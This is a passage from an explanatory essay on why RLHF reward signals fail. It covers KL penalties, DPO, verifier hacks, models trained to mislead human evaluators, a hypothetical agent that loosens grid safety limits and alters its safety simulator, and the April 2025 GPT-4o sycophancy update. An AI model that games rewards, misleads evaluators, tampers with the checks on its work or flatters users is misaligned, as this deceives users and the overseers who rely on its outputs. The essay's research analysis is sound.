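Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On Reddit posts, raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training against the ensemble doubled the length of the policy's summaries. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers, which gave it fewer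 chances to be wrong.

These examples do not all fit the same position. Raters showed no preference for lists, so the fault there probably lies in what the reward models learned, which fits the view that blames generalization. The longer summaries fit the amplification view better, because optimization turned a slight preference in the data into a large change in behaviour. The factual summaries look more like specification error, since a reward for accuracy alone gives no credit for detail.

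Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how ensembles measure uncertainty, which they do well near the data but underestimate far from it. A policy can move to a region where every member of the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction, and their agreement can be mistaken for certainty. They suspect that epistemic neural networks, another way to estimate uncertainty, may have the same weakness. Asghari and colleagues use such a network to choose which responses to compare, so errors could go unlabelled where the network underestimates uncertainty.

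## Is a badly chosen KL penalty an error of its own?

Developers choose the size of the KL penalty, β, rather than deriving it from the instructions or the labels. They could have good instructions, good labels and a good reward model and still choose a bad β, so a bad β is the best candidate for an independent mistake.

### How β changes the best policy

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

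J(π) = average of r(y) over π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the proxy reward. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this into J makes the π_ref terms cancel:

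J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof. In practice, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, nobody can list every response to compute π*, and PPO only approximates it.

In an invented example, a user asks about a medical symptom and the policy has three possible responses. The reference policy gives a vague answer 50% of the time, an accurate one 49.9% of the time and a false reassurance 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2.

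| β | Vague | Accurate | False reassurance | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 72.8% | 0.4% | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 7.4% | 90.4% | 2.2% | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 76.7% | 22.8% | 1.54 | 1.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 6.66 | 1.98 | −1.93 |

The true reward peaks near β = 0.4. A developer who chooses 0.1 instead loses 2.79 points with the same reward model.

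If the reward model scored the false reassurance correctly, at −2, the average true reward would be 0.73 at β = 1, 0.92 at β = 0.4 and almost exactly 1 at β = 0.1. This fits the earlier result that RLHF of any strength does no harm when the reward is correct. The average reward under π* never falls as 1/β increases, because its rate of change equals the variance of the reward under π*, which is never negative.

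The reward r and the penalty β enter the formula for π* only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A reward model that doubles every difference in score between responses leads to the same policy at β = 0.4 as a well-scaled one does at β = 0.2. Nobody could tell from the policy alone whether the developer chose β badly or the reward model exaggerated the differences.

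### Part of the goal or a limit on trust

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, which training tries to approximate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β as setting the size of the update. With a strong penalty the update is modest, and with a very weak one the reward counts almost as certain truth.

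On this view, training can fail because the target distribution doesn't describe the behaviour the developer wants, or because the policy doesn't get close enough to the target. Korbak and colleagues do not say which failure a badly chosen β would be. But β is part of the target, so their distinction implies that a bad choice is a specification error, because it defines the wrong target distribution.

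One of their examples shows that the form of the target is a choice. If a chatbot must never swear, the target can be defined without β by removing every response that contains swearing from the reference policy and scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion.

They also point out that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which can happen even when the reward is perfect. They attribute mode collapse to the training objective rather than to a misspecified reward. Under the definitions used here, specification error covers the whole stated goal, so mode collapse is still a specification error.

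The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes mode collapse to KL penalties that are too strong. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a stronger penalty brings the policy closer to the reference policy and its full variety. The survey also includes a theorem that the policy collapses onto one response without a penalty.

Others see the penalty as a limit on how far to trust an unreliable reward. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, its main purpose in RLHF is to limit the damage from reward errors by keeping the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on. On this view, a wrong β is a misjudgement of the reward's reliability, and the goal itself may be stated correctly.

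The two views give different advice when the reward model improves. A better reward model is no reason to change β if β describes the behaviour the developer wants, but β should fall if its purpose is to limit trust in the reward model. In the example, the best β is about 0.4 with the flawed reward, but with the correct reward, the average true reward keeps rising as β approaches zero. Aouad and colleagues take the second view when they recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

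A single β often has to both preserve variety and limit the effect of errors in the reward. A developer who wants varied stories needs some penalty even with a perfect reward, and may need a larger one if the reward is unreliable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view currently offers little guidance on choosing settings like β.

### Stopping early does much the same

If β had an effect of its own, policies trained with different penalties should differ in quality even at the same distance from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only made the score level off sooner, as stopping early would.

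The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence from the reference policy. This may be because, by the formula, no policy at the same divergence has a higher average proxy reward than π*. But the extra proxy reward only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so Gao and colleagues used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning runs.

They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO also discourages moving far from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs with no KL penalty were somewhat restrained. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

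The experiment is good evidence that β mainly controls optimization pressure, but it tested only penalties measured from the original policy. Ackermann and colleagues later got better summaries by measuring the penalty from a more recent policy, so the choice of reference policy can matter as well as β.

### The same fall without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for π* in reverse. If the policy is the optimum for some reward, then that reward must be β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, leaving

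β · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

DPO treats this as the difference between the scores of A and B and adjusts the policy until that difference predicts the raters' choices. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. It used seven values of the KL penalty β and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With weak penalties, the largest models did best after only about a quarter of a pass through the data.

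Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted them about equally well. The damage also depended on more than β. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

A strong penalty had a drawback too. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a summary predicted its implicit reward better when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simple features.

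They explain the fall with an example of three responses, A, B and C. The data contain one comparison in which a rater prefers A to B and another in which a rater prefers B to A, but C never appears. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. DPO then fits these data equally well with a policy that gives A and B 50% each and with one that gives them 1% each and C the other 98%.

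No choice of β fixes this example. DPO multiplies β by the difference between the log ratios of A and B, which is zero for both policies. The error arises because the comparisons don't include C, so how the trained model treats C depends on how it generalizes.

### Errors that no β can contain

A KL penalty can fail when the reward has rare but enormous errors. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, then for any chosen reward and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above that number and a KL divergence from the reference policy below that limit. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and the true reward has a light tail, such a policy can be essentially no better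 than the reference policy.

The proof uses a policy that gives slightly more probability to extremely overrated responses. For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time adds about 15 points to its average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats.

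If the errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy can gain at most 0.55 points from them at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, and at most 0.024 points at 0.0003 nats.

The formula for π* fails when the reward has a heavy upper tail. Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, is then infinite for every β, so no choice of β gives the penalized objective a maximum.

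Training would not necessarily find the harmful policies. According to the paper, the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and it is more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would grow together, which might still improve the true reward. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the problem but can create a specification error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to care about huge gains or losses.

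When errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, they cause no overoptimization, so a developer has no reason to keep β large. If the true reward also has no upper bound, it grows without limit as β approaches zero. A finite β is most useful when errors have light tails but depend on the true reward.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores were roughly normally distributed when Starling rated 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and when the Pythia-based model rated random text. Starling's scores on 30,000 random texts were harder to interpret.

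They also searched for texts that Starling overrated. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points. This suggests that the errors have light tails, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

### A penalty that follows the reward model's errors

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL divergence is the wrong distance to penalize. KL divergence averages the logarithm of w, the factor by which the policy has made each of its responses more likely. Chi-squared divergence depends on the average of w itself, which is the coverage coefficient C. A chi-squared penalty therefore directly limits C, and with it the earlier bound on the reward model's average error, √(C·ε²).

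Two policies with the same KL divergence can have very different bounds. In the earlier example, the reward model's only mistake is to give a worthless, one-in-a-million response a score of 1.

| Policy | KL (nats) | C | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,358 | 6.21 | 679 | 0.026 |
| Gives the worthless response half the time | 6.21 | 250,000 | 0.5 |

The reward model's average error on the second policy is 0.5. The KL penalty is the same for both policies, but the chi-squared penalty is several hundred times larger for the second.

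Huang and colleagues combine the KL and chi-squared penalties because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to zero, which prevents the rearrangement that DPO relies on. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty alone can let a response become up to about exp(R/β) times as likely. The combined penalty limits this factor to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 for the KL penalty alone and about 11 for the combined penalty.

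They illustrate the difference with a small problem. A safe response is worth 0.5, and the reference policy gives it half the time. Of two rare responses, one is worth 1 and the other 0, and all remaining responses are worth 0. The reference policy gives each rare response once in 2,000 times. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, and the reward model may then assign a reward of 1 to the wrong one.

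If this happens and β is 0.072, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the worthless rare response half the time, while the best policy under the combined penalty gives it 0.4% of the time. Doubling β would reduce the KL policy's rate to 3%, so a KL penalty could be enough in this problem if the developer chose β carefully. Huang and colleagues construct a more complicated problem to show that no choice of β fixes DPO in general.

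Their method still requires a choice of β. With M comparisons, its shortfall compared with a policy whose coverage coefficient is C is, ignoring constants, at most

√(C/M) + β·C + 1/(β·M)

The second term is the loss from a penalty that is too strong, and the third is the loss from overoptimization. The sum is smallest at β = 1/√(C·M), so four times as much data halves the best β. This supports the view that β limits trust. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from the data, because it depends on quantities the developer does not know.

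### Training with little or no penalty

Some recent training methods omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system for training models that write out long chains of reasoning. Its designers removed the penalty because such models move far from their starting point anyway. To avoid reward hacking, they also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that gives +1 if the final answer matches the known correct answer and −1 otherwise.

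The designers do not say that the new rule made the penalty unnecessary, but the combination makes sense if β limits how much training relies on the reward. An answer checker leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model does. However, it checks only the final answer, so it cannot detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports a similar test in machine translation. Without a KL penalty, responses first became shorter and then tended to grow longer, but translation quality had already improved substantially before they grew much longer. The paper measured quality with COMETKiwi, an automatic metric that may itself be flawed.

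Removing the penalty has a drawback even when the reward is reliable. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the policy from losing abilities it had before.

Developers can also vary the penalty within a response. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakens it where the original model was uncertain about what to write next. On addition problems, this worked better than a uniform penalty. A single overall coefficient cannot loosen the penalty only where the original model's predictions are least reliable.

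### How β does on the three tests

A badly chosen β can cause harm even with a perfect reward, but the harm is either insufficient optimization or a specification error. If β is too large, the policy keeps too many of the reference policy's faults. In the corrected three-response example, β = 1 gives a true reward of 0.73 when almost 1 is possible. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a related tradeoff near the end of training with a KL penalty, where making bad outputs rarer somewhat lowers the total score, penalty included.

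If the reward is correct, setting β too small does not lower the average true reward, but the policy may lose variety or old abilities. If the developer wanted to keep these, the objective left out part of the goal. A small β therefore does not produce a new kind of error on its own, because true reward falls only if the reward is flawed.

β passes the test of whether a developer can vary it alone. In ordinary RLHF, a developer can change it while keeping the labels, the reward model and the prompts fixed. Gao and colleagues' results suggest, however, that this changes optimization pressure in much the same way as training for longer or shorter. In DPO the test is harder to apply, because there is no separate reward model to keep fixed.

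β only partly passes the test of having its own repair. Raising it can prevent a fall without correcting the reward, as the change from 0.1 to 0.4 does in the example. But the right value depends on the reward's scale, the reward's errors and the amount of data, and no value is guaranteed to work when the errors are heavy-tailed. The case for treating a bad β as a separate source of error is therefore no stronger than the case for treating optimization pressure in general as one.

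## Does exploitation by the policy change the classification?

So far, we have treated optimization pressure as an amount, such as the number of samples or the size of β. But a trained policy can also find a flaw in its reward that nobody knew about. It may even create one, for example by writing wrong answers that are harder for raters to spot. If the policy can cause errors in the reward, there may be a stronger case for counting optimization as a separate source of error.

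### Rewards written as code

Developers often train coding and mathematics models against a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each response by running tests or comparing it with a known answer. This training uses no raters or reward model, so a wrong reward can't come from label error or from a reward model that generalizes badly. If the verifier accepts a wrong program, it rewards something the developer did not want, which is specification error. The remaining question is whether optimization adds to that error.

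In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) keep a flawed verifier fixed and study how the policy changes as it trains. They assume the verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The verifier gives correct responses and hacks the same score, so training raises the total share of accepted responses regardless of how many are hacks.

The share of hacks among accepted responses grows when the sum of two effects, hack bias and leakage, is positive. Hack bias arises because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are, and it is never negative. Leakage is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones.

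Suppose, for example, that a policy can give only three responses: one correct, one hack and one rejected, each with its own adjustable score. Gradient ascent on the acceptance rate raises the score of each accepted response in proportion to its current probability. If q is the hack's share of accepted responses, the hack bias is 2q and the leakage is −1, so the hack becomes more likely relative to the correct response whenever q is above one half. The table shows the training of a policy that starts out slightly more likely to give the hack than the correct response.

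| Accepted | Correct | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 15% |
| 64% | 21% | 43% |
| 82% | 23% | 59% |
| 96% | 18% | 78% |
| 99% | 11% | 88% |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while correctness peaks at about 23% and then declines towards zero. Swapping the two starting probabilities makes the correct response dominate instead, and the policy is right 88% of the time when the acceptance rate reaches 99%. The verifier and the training method are the same in both cases, so the harm depends on the starting policy as well as on the verifier's flaw. The example also shows that a policy can exploit a flaw without planning to, since nothing in this policy represents the verifier or looks for its weaknesses.

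In a real language model, different responses share parameters, so leakage can be positive and hacks can spread from a small share. Moya and colleagues report a language-model experiment in which the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell. They also cite studies in which reinforcement learning produced new exploits or amplified ones that models had learned during earlier fine-tuning.

Their other results support those who blame the reward. The training record contains the prompts, the responses and the verifier's decisions, and it would look the same whichever of the accepted responses were really correct. The record alone therefore cannot show whether hacks exist, and no correction based on it alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses. An audit, in which someone checks whether some of the accepted responses are correct, can work.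 In their experiments, a correction based on partial audits reduced hacks and raised correctness.

The audit repairs the specification because it adds information about what the developer wanted. The impossibility result is about guarantees, so limiting optimization can still help in a particular case. In the table, a developer who stops at 82% acceptance gets about twice as many correct responses as one who continues to 99%.

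Developers can also repair a coded reward whenever they find an exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, using a formula that rewarded similarity to human critiques. The model exploited the formula, and its benchmark results got worse as its training reward rose. The researchers then tried a stricter formula and a learned scorer, but a new exploit appeared late in a longer training run. Those who blame the reward can say that the second flaw was there from the start, but it did no visible harm until training had gone on long enough.

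Similar harm appears when the grader is a language model applying a written rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models that exploited such graders with models from clean training runs. The exploiting models did worse on benchmarks in the area they had trained on. Some lost little on a general benchmark scored by another language model, perhaps because that model rewarded the same features as the training grader. Exploitation also began at substantially different points in different runs.

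### More capable agents with the same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more harm with the same reward. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

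The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as the agents became more capable. For four of those five, it dropped abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt drop a phase transition.

One of these drops occurred when a self-driving car had to merge onto a busy highway. The developers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slows the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stop the car before it merges. The cars on the highway keep their speed, so the average speed rises, but the stopped car makes the average commute longer.

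In the insulin task, the proxy measured health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who needed the cheapest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall. This is plainly specification error, but the added cost to the patient depended on the agent's ability.

Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of capability, each in a single environment. Longer training, finer control over the cars and more accurate information about infections all eventually lowered the true reward. But the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases they examined, so a developer who checked only the correlation could have missed the problem.

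Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a language-model policy five times larger did not overoptimize more. There are at least three possible reasons for the difference:

- Gao and colleagues compared their two policies at the same KL divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues compared trained agents without holding distance fixed. A larger network may do more harm simply because it moves further from where it started.
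- A fivefold difference in size may be too small to cross a threshold that appears when networks differ by a factor of a hundred or more.
- Some exploits require skill. A very small network may be unable to control a car well enough to exploit the speed reward, while both of Gao and colleagues' policies could probably write text that the reward model overrated.

If the last explanation is right, capability determines which flaws a policy can exploit, and KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved. A developer can then make a reward more harmful just by using a larger network, without changing the reward or the training method. This supports the claim that an experimenter can vary optimization alone, although network size affects more than optimization. But greater capability is harmful only with certain flaws. Four of the nine flawed proxies caused no such fall in true reward,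 and in one version of Riverraid the larger agents generally earned more true reward as well.

### When there are too many outcomes to check

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed reward based only on outcomes. They say most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, and ask when reward hacking would become harmful.

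Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. One knows nothing about its environment and acts more or less at random, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. It is useless but safe. The other knows its environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, and it may rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, set between the performance levels of these two agents. They therefore attribute catastrophic risk to competence rather than incompetence.

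Their main theorem concerns how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/a) · D(V ‖ ε)

Here a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The number ε is the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between the distributions of two coins that come up heads with probabilities V and ε.

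The factor 1/a appears because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The reward therefore has to identify enough safe outcomes for at least one to be reachable.

The minimum depends heavily on the values assumed. If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is easy to supply. If a is one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive in practice. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. All of these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

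The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome provides no information about the reward of any other. Reward models are useful because this is false. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes form groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are possible in the same environments. Broad groups may not meet that condition, so the theorem does not establish how much ordinary generalization would help.

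A further theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to its safe, uninformed behaviour, and the weight on the reward, which corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formulas, is called optimization pressure. Under a mild condition, the theorem shows that however small the amount of information the designer can supply, some proxy containing no more than that amount does better than uninformed behaviour at some level of pressure. It does not show how to find that proxy or that level.

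This fits the view that optimization amplifies errors. Strong optimization could be safe with enough information, and a crude reward can be useful if optimization is weak enough. Another theoretical paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), acknowledges that, on an optimistic reading, its results show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely to arise.

### Training that makes evaluators worse

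The cases so far involve flaws that were present before training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training can make human evaluators less accurate.

In one task, a language model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments on this kind of task, and the other from general preferences between chatbot responses.

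The programming reward was code that accepted any program passing two simple tests. Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate human evaluators, who usually wrote a few simple tests. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.59 with those of humans, almost as high as the 0.63 between the humans themselves.

They then recruited 35 people to evaluate the answers and 10 computing students to evaluate the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and did not know whether it came from the model before or after training. The final column below shows how often evaluators approved wrong responses, counting only questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

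| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' overall error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' responses as on those from before training, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained question-answering models defended wrong answers more consistently, and the trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward instead, correctness improved and wrong responses misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the proxy rewards caused the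 problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

If developers used judgements like these to train their next reward model, optimization would have added errors to the labels. Wen and colleagues measured the evaluators' mistakes but did not train a reward model on them.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the question-answering experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was true.

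Chandna and colleagues first ran the original setup with the general reward model and got a similar result. The proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the exploitation disappeared.

The missing text may not be the whole explanation. In a further run that used the shortened passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. No run tested the new language model and the new prompt separately, so it is unclear which of them prevented the fall.

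Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often cannot read everything either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the experiment exaggerates its effect in ordinary RLHF.

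Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they tested only one of the two question-answering rewards. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of its prompts too. The measured increase in the evaluators' errors is therefore still real, but it comes from models trained under unusual conditions. It shows that training a model can make people worse at judging its output, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

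The replication also supports attributing the error to the reward. A reward model without access to the passage is badly specified for a task about that passage. When the reward model received the full text, training on the same kind of preferences made the answers more accurate. But the policy received the full text too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

### Whether exploitation is a fourth source

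Wen and colleagues' result is the strongest reason so far to add a fourth category, because optimization appears to produce the error as well as expose it. Evaluators with the same instructions and time limits approved 41% of the original model's wrong answers and 65% of the trained model's. Labels might therefore be accurate enough for the original model but not for the trained one.

A flawless grader would leave nothing to exploit, so exploitation, like optimization pressure, cannot produce error on its own. Those who attribute the error to the reward can also argue that the evaluators need not have changed. They may always have tended to believe well-argued wrong answers, and training produced more such answers. On this account, the result is distribution shift, with people in place of a reward model.

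However, a grader can look flawless because it is almost always right about the original model's responses, yet still be wrong about the responses that optimization selects, as the example of false reassurances showed.

The reply is less convincing when the policy can alter the grader itself. Wang and colleagues classify exploits by their targets, which range from surface features such as length to the tests, tools and logs that people use to check the work. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for few outages and good results in a safety simulator. A capable agent might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then modify the simulator, which could have been accurate until then.

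One can still call this specification error because the reward did not penalize changing the simulator, but one can say the same about any exploit after discovering it, so the claim is again true by definition. The forum post *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* gives a similar example, in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to win through a glitch in the game's physics. A developer might reasonably blame the reward, the physics or the learning algorithm, since changing any of them could fix the problem.

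A commenter on that post objects that a list of root causes is of little use unless it divides the problem into parts that developers can solve separately. Exploitation makes the three accepted sources harder to fix separately, because a developer can fix the instructions, check the labels and then train a policy whose responses cause new labelling errors.

This dependence does not settle whether optimization is a fourth source. Unclear instructions can also cause raters to make mistakes, yet people still count specification error and label error separately. A new category would add little to the diagnosis in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where one can describe the harm as label error caused by optimization. But it would remind developers that label quality can change during training.

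That matters for repairs that rely on fresh labels. In the earlier experiment on iterated RLHF, new comparisons reduced overoptimization, but they came from a gold reward model whose scores were correct by definition. Human raters may become less accurate as the policy gets better at winning their approval, so collecting more of their judgements could repeat the error instead of correcting it.

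## Attributing one deployed failure: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' approval. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users when it should not have. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model congratulated them on "stepping into something very big".

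### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI published two explanations of the failure. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

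Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company released the update because of the test users' positive reactions.

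OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

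### Four ways to classify the failure

The classification matters in practice because each one suggests a different repair.

The failure was a specification error if the combined rewards favoured the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's explanation best supports this reading, since its main claim is that the primary reward lost influence. On this reading, the written goal was right, but the rewards used in training did not match it. For example, suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, while the thumbs reward scores it three points above. If the developer multiplies the thumbs reward by a weight w and adds it to the primary reward, the flattering answer's lead is 3w − 1. The flattering answer wins when w is above one third, so the repair is to lower the weight below that.

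The failure was a label error if OpenAI meant the ratings to measure quality but users gave a thumbs-up to agreeable answers. OpenAI says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses, but it gives no figures. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that share it. ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts. The repair would be to use better raters or correct for the bias. However, a user who gives a pleasant answer a thumbs-up may be reporting their reaction accurately. If so, the mistake is to reward that reaction, which is again a specification error.

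The case for generalization error is weaker. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so a reward model could have been scoring unfamiliar kinds of conversations. But if the thumbs reward had simply overrated responses that users disliked, the A/B test should have revealed it. Instead, users seemed to like the new model. The primary reward may still have failed to generalize, for example by missing new kinds of flattery. New labels on the updated model's responses could fix that.

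The last possibility is that OpenAI trained too hard on a signal that was useful in small amounts. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that the thumbs signal overpowered the primary rewards, and his intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move. If he is right, flattery could have taken over late in training with the reward weights unchanged, and stopping sooner would have helped. OpenAI's accounts neither support this nor rule it out. "Small amounts" could also mean either a small weight on the signal, which is part of the specification, or a small number of training steps, which means light optimization pressure.

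### What preferences reward and what optimization adds

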